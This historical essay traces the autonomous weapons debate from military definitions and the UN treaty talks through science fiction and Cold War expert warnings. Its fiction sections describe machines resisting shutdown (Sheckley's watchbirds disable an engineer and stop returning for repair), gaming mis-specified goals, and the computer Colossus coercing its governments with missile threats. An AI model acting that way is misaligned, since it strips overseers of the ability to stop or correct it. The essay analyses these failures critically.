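# The debate over autonomous weapons before the campaigns: fiction, hobbyists, soldiers and scholars, and what reached the treaty talks

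## What an autonomous weapon is, and what already existed before 2012

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Novelists were imagining such machines by the end of the nineteenth century, and the US Navy owned a simple one by the 1980s. Diplomats took up the subject much later, within about a year of a November 2012 report against "killer robots" by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. Two days after that report, the US Department of Defense issued a policy that Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the first of its kind in the world. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, began work in April 2013, and in May the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. According to Human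 Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The talks that followed were still going on in November 2026. That month, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), US and Russian opposition kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations.

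Some of the relevant weapons were thirty years old by 2012, and one family was nearly seventy, so new hardware does not explain the timing of the campaigns. How old the problem looks depends on what counts as a machine choosing a target.

### Selecting and attacking

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department kept that definition when it revised the policy in 2023, dropping only the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. "Engage" is the military word for attack. "Select" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech and refers to deciding that a particular object or group of objects will be attacked.

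To qualify as autonomous, a weapon must both select and attack targets on its own. A surveillance drone that picks out tanks and reports them to headquarters doesn't qualify, because it doesn't attack them. A remotely operated weapon such as the Predator drone doesn't qualify either, because a person at a distance orders every shot. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon can find possible targets, track them, identify them, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile to the target, and still count as semi-autonomous as long as a person decided which target to hit.

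Guided missiles are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons, because they steer themselves and many cannot be recalled after launch. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon policy, argues in *Army of None* that "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." He compares two weapons that target enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour and has a range of a little over 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. That leaves it no time to search for a target, and a crew that fires it without knowing of a specific radar has probably wasted it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours and cover 500 kilometres. Its crew need to know only that radars may be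 somewhere in the area, and the Harpy selects which one to destroy, though it need not be more intelligent than the HARM.

That is a good test, though some weapons are hard to classify under it. The Pentagon policy counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's sensor comes on. The label therefore depends partly on what the crew knows and does. American pilots use the term "maddog" for launching one air-to-air missile with its radar off and letting it go after the first thing it detects. If a pilot fires it that way with no particular aircraft in mind, an ordinary guided missile comes close to being an autonomous weapon.

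Diplomats were still working out this boundary in 2026. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used three verbs, "identify, select, and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded concerns that adding "identify" would narrow the definition. A weapon that merely reacts to heat or noise arguably identifies nothing. The group adopted its final report, which includes a working definition, by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair put two understandings on record before the adoption. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The second is that people planning an attack have chosen the target if they single out a particular formation,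 but the machine has chosen it if they name only a category and the machine decides which members to hit. By that reading, planners who specify the radar on a particular hill have chosen the target, while those who specify any radar in a valley have left the choice to the machine.

### One gun, three settings

People in this debate describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part after activation.

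Suppose a warship carries a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles. The radar detects one six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which leaves twenty seconds before the missile reaches the ship.

- In the loop: the gun tracks the missile, swings round to point at it and shows it on a screen. Then it waits. If the sailor at the console presses the button, it fires. If the sailor freezes, or suspects that the blip is a friendly aircraft, it stays silent and the missile keeps coming.
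- On the loop: the gun does everything as before but opens fire as soon as the missile meets the conditions the crew set earlier, such as speed and direction. The sailor watches and can order it to stop.
- Out of the loop: the crew has switched the gun on, and nobody is at the console, or the console has no means of interrupting. Whatever meets the conditions draws fire.

The barrel, the radar and most of the software are the same in every setting. If the person does nothing, the weapon holds its fire when that person is in the loop but shoots when they are on the loop. Scharre reports that some real defensive systems let crews switch between approving attacks and supervising them. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) points out that this makes a ban hard to police, because if full autonomy comes down to a software switch, an inspector can hardly tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously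 at a given moment.

The middle setting can also give a person less control than it suggests. If six missiles arrive together instead of one, the sailor can no longer judge each target and can only decide whether to leave the gun running. The Pentagon policy classes supervised weapons as autonomous for this or a similar reason, since they need no human input to attack. It permits them to defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not to select human beings as targets. Weapons that fall outside the permitted uses need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

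### The weapons that were already there

The earliest candidates are the acoustic homing torpedoes of 1943. The German Falke ran 400 metres from the submarine that launched it, then steered towards the sound of ships. Only three submarines used it in combat before the Zaunkönig, which was fast enough to catch warships, replaced it. Submarine crews learned to dive and go silent after firing so that the torpedo would not turn back towards their own propellers. The Allies towed noisemakers behind their ships to draw it away. Scharre classes these torpedoes with guided missiles because they corrected the aim of a captain who had already found a target. But a captain who fired one into a convoy could not be certain which ship it would hit.

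The gun described above has a real counterpart in Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980. In automatic mode, it detects incoming missiles and fires on them without waiting for an order. Scharre counts at least thirty countries with similar supervised defences, some on ships and others protecting bases or armoured vehicles. These weapons target objects rather than people, and their supervisors are usually close enough to shut them down.

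The Tomahawk anti-ship missile was in American service from 1982 to 1994. A ship or submarine fired it over the horizon towards where a Soviet vessel might be. On arrival it flew a search pattern, and if its sensors found a ship, it attacked. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, and says nobody recognised it as such at the time. The label is open to some doubt, because Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre that a helicopter or patrol aircraft normally had to spot an enemy ship first, so a person often had a particular vessel in mind. The search pattern was there in case the vessel had moved. But the missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to find the wrong one. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", and the navy never used it in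 combat.

Harpy, in service by the 1990s, is a clearer example, since its crew can launch it with no specific radar in view and no person approves the attack. Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The American CAPTOR, a naval mine, is an odder example. It sat on the seabed through the 1980s and 1990s and, when it detected a target, released a torpedo that could chase the target for up to 8,000 yards. The Pentagon policy does not cover mines.

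The last example is the South Korean sentry gun, which a Samsung company unveiled in 2006 and South Korea placed on its border with the North. Unlike the earlier examples, it targets people. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire without an operator's approval. If it can, it is an autonomous weapon, but if an operator must approve each shot, it is a remotely operated weapon with automatic detection.

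### Why some people called them old and others called them future

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". Three years later Sauer, a supporter of a ban, found only "precursor systems and technology demonstrators". Scharre, however, dates the first fully autonomous weapon to 1982. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out-of-the-loop weapons already in use, because a human supervisor reacts so much more slowly than the machine.

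These writers largely agree about the machines. Sauer distinguishes "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones. An automatic weapon, such as Phalanx, is fixed to a ship or trailer, fires at objects, and repeats programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon would move through open, disorderly surroundings for long periods, attack various targets and perhaps learn as it went. Sauer concedes that the division is artificial and hides a grey area, but reports a tacit understanding among experts and diplomats in Geneva that the talks were mainly about autonomous weapons. This division allowed campaigners to seek a ban on future weapons without asking thirty governments to switch off the guns protecting their sailors.

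The drawback is that the meaning of "autonomous" then keeps changing. Scharre observes that people tend to reserve the word for systems nobody has built yet, and to call the same systems "automated" once they exist and seem familiar. A definition by function avoids this problem, but it puts a gun that shoots at missiles in the same class as a gun that shoots at people. The distinction between them has to be made on other grounds, chiefly legal ones.

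### The rules an attacker must keep

Three duties that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, places on attackers come up repeatedly in the debate. Distinction requires them to direct attacks at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also spare anyone who surrenders or is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness, and it is a crime even to order that there be no survivors, known as giving "no quarter".

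Phalanx seldom tests any of these rules when it fires at a missile over open sea, since a missile cannot, for example, surrender. A gun that fires at people tests all of them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking them. A weapon that is free to search for targets raises another difficulty, even when the targets are objects, because the longer it searches, the older the human judgement behind its attack. The committee's example is a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it goes back to carrying passengers.

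### What a story can prove

Much of the early argument about these weapons took place in fiction. Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that the term is so unclear, despite its many definitions, that people fill the gaps with imagination, and that visions of the weapons affect policy and investment, as the real machines do. Some armed forces also deliberately use invented scenarios when they plan. This is a reason to take the stories seriously, but it does not show what effect any particular story had.

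A published story about a machine that chooses whom to kill shows that soldiers and campaigners could have come across the idea by a certain date, but not that any of them did. A close resemblance between a story and a later weapon is little better as evidence of influence, since two people facing the same problem can reach the same answer independently. A claim of influence needs a record of the connection, such as an engineer naming the book or a campaigner citing the film. Without one, a story shows only that the idea already existed by 2012.

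## Machines that choose whom to kill in fiction, 1898–1963

### Machines against machines

The hopeful version of the idea came from the inventor Nikola Tesla, who meant it as a forecast. His patent of November 1898, *Method of and Apparatus for Controlling Mechanism of Moving Vessels or Vehicles*, described a boat that an operator could steer by radio. The operator turned a switch through four positions, and each step sent a short burst of electrical waves. On board, the burst made a small cylinder of metal grains conduct electricity, which closed a relay. Clockwork then flipped the cylinder to reset it for the next signal. Successive bursts swung the rudder to port, stopped it, swung it to starboard and stopped it again. A rapid series of bursts did not move the rudder but set off whatever other device the boat carried. According to PBS's *A Revolutionary Demonstration*, Tesla showed a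 steel model about four feet long at Madison Square Garden that year, and patent examiners who had doubted his claims accepted them after seeing it work.

Tesla's weapon was remotely operated, since a person ordered everything it did. He wrote that its "certain and unlimited destructiveness" would tend to bring permanent peace.

In *The Problem of Increasing Human Energy*, a long magazine essay published in June 1900, Tesla called it a profound mistake to think that more destructive guns would stop war, and admitted that he had long thought so himself. He now proposed that machines fight each other in place of people. Each war would need fewer soldiers than the last, until the nations became spectators at a contest without bloodshed. This would take more than a boat steered by an operator. Tesla forecast an automaton with its "own mind" that could operate by itself. It would be able to follow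 a course or obey orders given long before, distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not, and store impressions that changed how it acted later.

*Science and Fiction* (1900), a review published that July, criticized "naive verbal analogies" and praise for inventions that Tesla had yet to make. Other periodicals simply repeated his prediction, in pieces such as *Human Energy increased* (1900), a short notice that explained his automata. The idea was still circulating in February 1922, when the magazine *Science and Invention* printed an illustration, now reproduced by PBS, of war as a "mere contest" between machines.

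Tesla's argument that war between machines would be bloodless has a gap. A country whose machines are defeated has lost only money, so it has little reason to surrender unless the winner can now use its own machines against that country's people. The war stays bloodless only if the winner holds back, which the machines' design does not ensure.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek put his machines to the use Tesla had left out. His play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for servitude, though his robots are artificial people made of living tissue. A factory on an island sells them as cheap labour. Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English, describes in the collection edited by Bächle and Bareis how the company grows rich, inequality grows with it, and customers start buying robots as soldiers to put down uprisings. The robots then unite and kill every human except a builder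 called Alquist.

In Čapek's play, one of the factory's scientists has secretly altered some of the robots to make them more like people, so the robots in use are no longer what the directors think they sold. All the robots come from one factory and one pattern, which makes it easy for them to recognise a common cause. The general manager proposes building a factory in each country to make robots of different colours and languages that will hate one another, but he thinks of this too late. Nobody has a way to recall the robots already sold, and the company could never stop making them because of the demand. Čapek wrote in 1923 that this machinery "must not stop", because stopping would ruin thousands of lives.

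### Restraint written into the machine

Isaac Asimov, an American writer trained in chemistry, was tired of robots that turned on their makers. He thought of robots as industrial products that manufacturers would fit with safety devices, as they do other dangerous tools. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out three laws, ranked so that each gives way to the ones before it. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders, and the third requires it to protect itself. These laws are the best-known statement of the idea that restraint can be built into a machine. In the 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed built-in rules for real weapons.

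Asimov spent much of his career finding faults in the scheme. In "Runaround" itself, someone casually orders a robot to fetch material from a dangerous pool on Mercury. The robot is an expensive model with an unusually strong instinct for self-protection, so it circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance, while the men who need the material wait. "Little Lost Robot" (1947) concerns a government project whose staff work near mild radiation. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so the project orders some robots without the clause that forbids letting people come to harm. The plot is about what those robots might do.

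Asimov's hardest case involving a weapon is in *The Naked Sun* (1957), where a roboticist is planning warships run by robot brains. Such a ship would attack any vessel it was sent against because it would assume that other ships had no people in them either. It would not knowingly break Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human. The law therefore protects people only if the robot recognises them, and a builder who wants a lethal machine need only prevent it from doing so. Taken literally, the law is also useless to an army, because it forbids harming anyone, while the law of war requires the much more difficult task of distinguishing people who may be attacked from those who may not.

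In *Watchbird* (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, February 1953), Robert Sheckley gave a rule quite close to Asimov's to a machine that could learn. Watchbirds are small flying robots that patrol a city to prevent murder. When one picks up the brain waves and glandular changes of someone about to kill, it dives and delivers an electric shock. The first models catch only about seventy per cent of murderers, because the rest give off no such signs. The manufacturers add learning circuits to find these murderers.

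An engineer in the story lists what is built in:

1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
4. Some murderers do not.
5. Data that fit the second condition can identify those.

He calls this foolproof. It works at first, and violent crime falls by half, then by half again. A watchbird kills a professional gunman who feels nothing as he takes aim, the kind of case the learning circuits were meant for. Then one knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, a hunter, and a fisherman with a hungry family. A mild shock kills an old man who is chasing a fly with a newspaper. A patient dies because the birds treat cutting as violence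 and won't let the surgeon operate. Later they also protect cars from drivers who reach for the ignition key and soil from farmers who try to plough it.

The first of two separate faults here is a wrong objective. Cattle and fish are living organisms, so the written definition of murder covered slaughtering and fishing from the day it was installed. The designers had assumed that everyone knew what murder meant. The engineer says they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen, the manufacturer who had doubts all along, replies that to do that "we'd have to know just why and what murder is", and if they knew, they would not need the birds.

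The second fault comes from learning, which leads the watchbirds to class cars as living organisms. When one factory shuts down about a quarter of its watchbirds, the remaining birds process this as a loss of function in something that moves and senses, and from then on they class themselves as alive. They then extend the category to cars, which are also metal machines that run. Because every bird shares its data with all the others, a mistake made in one place takes effect across the country almost at once.

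The same chain of reasoning leads the birds to count being switched off as murder. They have no central control and can be turned off only when they come in for weekly repairs. They stop coming because the order to preserve life takes priority over the order to return, and an engineer who tries to deactivate one ends up unconscious. Sheckley is careful to show that this resistance requires no ambition. He describes the birds as having no consciousness, and a character mocks the idea that they might wake up and want to rule the world.

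The birds turn to routine killing because they record a steep rise in murders since they went into service. The count has risen because their definition of murder now includes much more. Their original instructions allow them to kill a murderer if all else fails, and the figures seem to show that all else has failed. Meanwhile people starve, which the birds ignore because nobody has committed an act.

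Of all these stories, "Watchbird" has the mechanism that is easiest to check step by step. Its weak point is the engineering around the machine. Real manufacturers would probably have tested the bird on a farm before putting one in every town, and someone would have fitted a radio command to shut it down. Sheckley explains these oversights by saying that everybody was in a hurry to save lives.

### Telling friend from enemy

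Unlike the watchbird, a battlefield weapon must distinguish friends from enemies. In two stories from the following fifteen months, the means of doing so fails.

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) is set in the last stage of a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and an American-led United Nations force. The Americans were losing until they produced "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that burrow into the ash, sense the warmth of a living body and attack the throat. A claw can't tell a Russian from an American, so soldiers on the American side wear a wristband that gives off radiation to disable nearby claws. Claws will attack a soldier who loses his band "no matter what his uniform".

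That solution is simple but dangerous, because the claws attack anything warm by default and spare only people who carry protection. They kill rats, and they would kill a civilian, a medic or a man with his hands up. At the start of the story, they kill a Russian messenger who crosses the lines with an offer to talk. The soldiers watching him hold their fire because they know the claws will kill him without their help.

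Then the wristband stops working, because the claws' factories have begun to design new models by themselves and line them with lead. The factories had one measure of success, getting to human beings, and the wristband was among the things that prevented it, so the change can be explained without malice. The new models also look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch who begs to be let into the bunker. Another is a small boy with a teddy bear, and once the first is inside, hundreds of identical boys follow. Dick chose the disguises well, since a decent soldier and the law of war would both spare such people. After a few weeks, no one on either side can safely help a casualty or a child.

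In Walter M. Miller's "I Made You", which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in March 1954, the weapon is damaged rather than redesigned. The machine, nicknamed Grumbler, guards a patch of the Moon and destroys whatever comes into range. Battle damage has spoiled its ability to recognise its own side, but its guns and its sense of territory still work. One of the technicians who made it is trapped nearby. He tries to tell it who he is, but Grumbler doesn't recognise him, treats his words as noise from an intruder, and kills him. Schlock Value's *I Made You* (2018), an admiring review, notes that Miller reveals the background piece by piece. This suits the story, much of which stays close to the machine.

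Miller's story is the plainest account of failed recognition in this group, and in some ways the most believable, because the machine needs no learning and almost no intelligence, only a part that can fail without disabling the others. When its identification fails, Grumbler keeps firing. A designer could have made it hold fire instead, but then an enemy could disarm it by breaking the same part. That is presumably why an army would choose to have it keep firing, even though this kills the technician in the story.

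### Why the builders let go

These writers had to explain why sensible people would hand such decisions to machines, and their explanations vary more than their disasters. The motive is sales in *R.U.R.* and fear of the other side in "Second Variety", where a soldier twice regrets in the opening pages that his side built the claws, and both times the answer is that the Russians would have invented them otherwise.

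Algis Budrys's "First to Serve", also from 1954, follows a military project to build a robot soldier called Pim. According to Schlock Value's *"First to Serve" by Algis Budrys* (2018), the researcher in charge finds that only a fully autonomous robot would repay the effort, time and money. A machine that needs constant instruction still occupies a soldier. This practical argument about staffing would apply even if nobody wanted machines to make moral choices.

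In Sheckley's story, the manufacturers give up control of their machines for the sake of speed. When the watchbirds have to be destroyed, they rush out Hawks, armoured machines that have better weapons and learn faster. They reject remote control as too slow and leave out the restricting circuits they had meant to add to the watchbirds, because restrictions would take time to devise. The Hawks therefore repeat the watchbirds' original fault, but in machines built to kill rather than to prevent killing. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when they run out of watchbirds, and suggests designing something to hunt the Hawks. In the last lines, a Hawk learns that metal birds are only one type of living organism.

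Dick takes the same idea furthest, to weapons that produce weapons. His underground factories start as ordinary automated plants, building claws to designs from technicians on the Moon. People keep away because the claws are dangerous. The claws learn to repair themselves, and then the factories begin changing the designs. By the time the Russians ask for talks, the American command can't call off its own offensive, so it has nothing to negotiate with.

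Self-production also means that no human knows what the enemy looks like. The survivors have found metal plates marked for the first and third varieties and spend most of the story trying to work out which of them is the second. The hero, Major Hendricks, settles on a soldier named Klaus, who turns out to be a fourth. The second is Tasso, the woman who has just shot Klaus and saved the major's life. Hendricks realises this only when a line of identical Tassos walks towards him, after he has sent her off in an escape rocket with the signals that will open the Moon base to her. Each Tasso carries a bomb that is deadly to the other varieties, because the factories do not communicate and have started to arm against each other. Machines end up fighting machines, as Tesla had imagined, but only after they have disposed of the people.

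### Weapons that outlast their orders

The later stories portray the machines more favourably. Keith Laumer's Bolos, which first appeared in "Combat Unit" (1960), are enormous self-directing tanks with a soldier's sense of honour. They identify targets correctly, love their regiment and would never consider rebelling. Laumer presents these perfectly obedient machines as the opposite of Čapek's robots.

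Laumer's "The Last Command" (1967) shows how an obedient machine can still fail. After a battle, the authorities bury a wrecked, radioactive Bolo tank deep underground, assuming it is dead. Seventy years later, blasting for a construction project wakes it. It takes the explosions for enemy fire, digs itself out and advances on a peaceful city, as its duty would have required in the war it remembers. Modern weapons don't stop it. An old man who once commanded it walks out and orders it away, and the radiation kills him. The machine was loyal throughout, but it was acting on outdated information, and only its former commander's voice could recall it.

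Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers first appeared in January 1963 in "Fortress Ship", later retitled "Without a Thought". They are automated warships, each the size of a small moon or a large city, depending on the story, that a long-dead race sent out to destroy its enemies. The builders worded the order broadly, to destroy all life, and the ships are still carrying it out across the galaxy, with nobody left who has the authority to cancel it. A block of decaying radioactive material inside each ship supplies random choices of tactics, so that neither its opponents nor its builders could predict its next move.

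The Bolo and the Berserker share a fault that an engineer would call loss of recall. It does not depend on how clever or good the machine is, and even a naval mine has it. The stories add mobility and judgement, so the forgotten weapon searches for people instead of waiting for a ship to pass.

### Whether any of this counts as a forecast

Heffernan would object to much of the reading above. In her 2025 chapter, she criticizes the habit of describing autonomous weapons as science fiction come true, and she blames it for two kinds of damage.

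Heffernan argues that it misrepresents the weapons by encouraging people to talk as if a machine, which has no mind, could make decisions. In her view, this draws attention away from the companies that sell the weapons and the governments that buy them. She would rather ask whose interests the projects serve. She places the weapons in the history of the arms trade and cites a world market for military artificial intelligence worth $8.58 billion in 2023.

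Reading fiction as prediction also spoils the fiction. Robots in stories are a way of thinking about what it is to be human, and Heffernan argues that the disaster in *R.U.R.* comes from treating people as efficient machines. A visitor to the factory, Miss Glory, mistakes a robot for a woman and the directors for robots. Čapek insisted that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Heffernan also quotes the novelist Octavia Butler, who denied any gift for prediction and said she had taken problems people were neglecting and given them about thirty years to grow. The objection applies equally to generals who invoke the *Terminator* films and to researchers who dismiss them as unrealistic, since both judge the films as though they were technical reports.

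She is surely right about *R.U.R.*, and "Watchbird" also supports her. Sheckley's story is about procurement as well as a badly written definition of murder. Seven companies hold regional monopolies on the birds under government contract. Their representatives cheer when the president approves the scheme, and when people begin to die, one of them opens the emergency meeting by saying that the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial".

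But a reader can take a mechanism from a story without treating the story as a prophecy. Sheckley's story moves step by step from "stop violence against living organisms" to a surgeon kept from his patient, and any reader can check whether each step holds. The argument doesn't depend on when or where the story is set. It also doesn't require the machine to have a mind, and Sheckley says outright that the birds have none. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require one either, since it is based on what the weapon does after someone activates it. Heffernan's complaint about language applies more to Dick, whose narrator calls the claws alive, although even there a soldier answers that they are only "machines with a job".

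A historian can also reply that if officials treat stories as forecasts, the stories are part of how policy came about, even if that is a poor way to read them. Bächle and Bareis point out that armed forces do plan with invented scenarios.

We can't tell from these stories how often a real weapon would fail, or whether it would fail more often than a frightened young soldier with a rifle. Almost every machine in them goes wrong, but a magazine editor in 1953 had little use for a story in which the watchbirds worked, so the failures are evidence of what editors bought. Tesla's essay is different because he meant it as a prediction, and it can be checked against the wars fought since.

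## Computers in charge of war, in fiction and in expert warnings, 1947–1991

Dick's claws and Sheckley's watchbirds hunt people, whereas a computer in charge of nuclear missiles only has to send an order, which nobody may be able to take back. During the Cold War, such a computer became the more common fear among both novelists and people who worked on military systems. They worried less about whether a machine could recognise a target than about whether anyone could stop it in time.

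### Wiener on stopping a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener 1947).

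Wiener wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. In his view, the physicists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He admitted that the researcher could get the paper from the government anyway, but his public refusal was meant for other scientists who might receive similar requests. Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, adds that Wiener cancelled a talk on calculating machines because the military was paying for the conference.

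In the letter, Wiener objected that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He was wrong about that, since missiles such as HARM target radars. He did not object to machines making decisions.

The main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), an article in *Science*, was a program that played checkers. The programmer gives it a list of things to count, such as pieces won and freedom to move, and a weight for each. The program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest total. A learning version stops from time to time, compares the games it won with those it lost, and changes the weights. After ten to twenty hours of learning, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that people should stop taking comfort in the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in.

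He thought that learning machines might well end up controlling "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of those to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games, which have rules for who wins. If the rules give points for destroying enemy bombers and deduct too few for losing cities, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys its own country. Sheckley's watchbirds had the same fault, but people could see it in what the birds did, while a mistake in the scoring of a nuclear war game might stay hidden until the war.

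Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough, because the operator must learn early enough that something is wrong. If the machine works faster than people can follow, he wrote, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because no signals arrive about where the limbs are. In his more ordinary example, a factory owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped making bottles.

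### Kahn's doomsday machine

In the same year, Herman Kahn described a weapon designed to be unstoppable in his book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn was a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He imagined the United States spending about $10 billion to bury a device that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would connect the device to hundreds of sensors around the country and set it off if five nuclear bombs exploded over American territory. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

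The machine is meant to fix a weakness in ordinary deterrence. A president whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so an enemy might attack in the hope that the president won't retaliate. The machine removes that hope because nobody can call off the retaliation. Kahn called it close to the ideal way to deter a direct attack, "barring such things as coding errors".

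He then rejected the machine because a failure would kill too many people, and "too automatically", with no chance for a human being to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that without the machine there is a one in 100 chance each year of a war that kills 600 million people, an average of 6 million deaths a year. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner and colleague of Kahn's, writes in *Omnicide* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted a toll of 600 million for American war plans in the early 1960s. Now suppose that the machine deters every deliberate attack but goes off by mistake once in 400 years on average. War becomes four times rarer, but it kills all three billion people then alive, and the average rises to 7.5 million deaths a year. A sufficiently reliable machine would bring the average below 6 million, so the case for building one depends on an error rate that nobody could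 measure in advance.

Kahn also considered a more ambitious version, in which the United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and the computer would blow up the world if it detected any of them. The Soviets would rush to build their own doomsday machine, and the first paragraph of each side's list would probably forbid the other to build one.

The Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. Kahn wanted it to be both inexorable and controllable to some degree, but these qualities conflict, because anything that lets a leader call off the retaliation also lets an enemy hope that the leader will do so. He had worried that some colonel would issue a formal requirement for a Doomsday Machine, and was surprised and pleased that everyone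 he asked found the idea unacceptable.

### Recalling the bombers

Ellsberg reports that Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine and its name from Kahn after discussing it with him, so this link between an expert and a film is documented. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviets have just switched on a doomsday machine, which will go off if they are attacked or if anyone tries to disarm it, but they have not yet announced it. Strangelove, the president's adviser, complains that such a machine is pointless "if you keep it a secret". The American president and the Soviet premier respond sensibly. They talk, share information, and recall or shoot down nearly all the planes. But one bomber with a damaged radio gets through, and the machine goes off as designed.

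*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler and a 1964 film, is about an accidental nuclear attack, with no madman or doomsday machine. Radar picks up an airliner that has strayed off course, and American bombers fly to their holding points as a precaution. A faulty component then sends six of them an attack order. In the film, the president radios the lead pilot, but the pilot has orders to ignore voices at this stage because the enemy could imitate them. Moscow is destroyed, and the president has New York bombed to persuade the Soviets that the attack was an accident.

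Both plots depend on the same precaution. An air force has to expect forged recall messages, so it trains its crews or builds its radios to reject any message that arrives in the wrong form. This also blocks a genuine recall sent in the wrong form, which is a problem outside fiction too, whatever the stories' faults.

Time magazine called *Fail-Safe* a cruel book and said the real procedure was the reverse of the one it described. A bomber at its holding point had to turn back unless the pilot received a positive order to go on, so a breakdown in communications would bring the planes home. The philosopher Sidney Hook complained that the book made the risks of defending freedom seem larger than the danger from its enemies. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, called the incidents in the film "deliberate lies", in a passage that Isegoria's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’*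 (2014) reproduces.

Burdick and Wheeler had also claimed that "the laws of probability" made such an accident certain in the end. This is true of any event whose yearly chance stays above some fixed level, but it gives little idea of when the event will happen. At one in a thousand a year, the chance over fifty years is about 5 per cent, and engineers can reduce the yearly chance in the meantime.

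The Air Force made its own film in reply, *SAC Command Post*, but apparently never showed it. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, points out that the film omitted two facts: bomber crews had some ability to use their weapons without orders, and President Eisenhower's administration had begun giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Kubrick's general relies on a plan of this kind. A former deputy secretary of defense had dismissed the idea that anyone could authorise a nuclear attack without the president. *Time* was right about the faulty component, but Kubrick's satire was more accurate than the official denials about who could authorise an attack.

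### Three other ways to lose control

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the American government gives a computer control of its missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no spy, saboteur or panicking politician can interfere. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and makes contact. When the two governments cut the link, both machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus has orders to prevent war, and it obeys them by threatening to destroy cities. Jones's contribution was to show that protection against tampering also shuts out the owner, so nobody can add an exception to the orders later.

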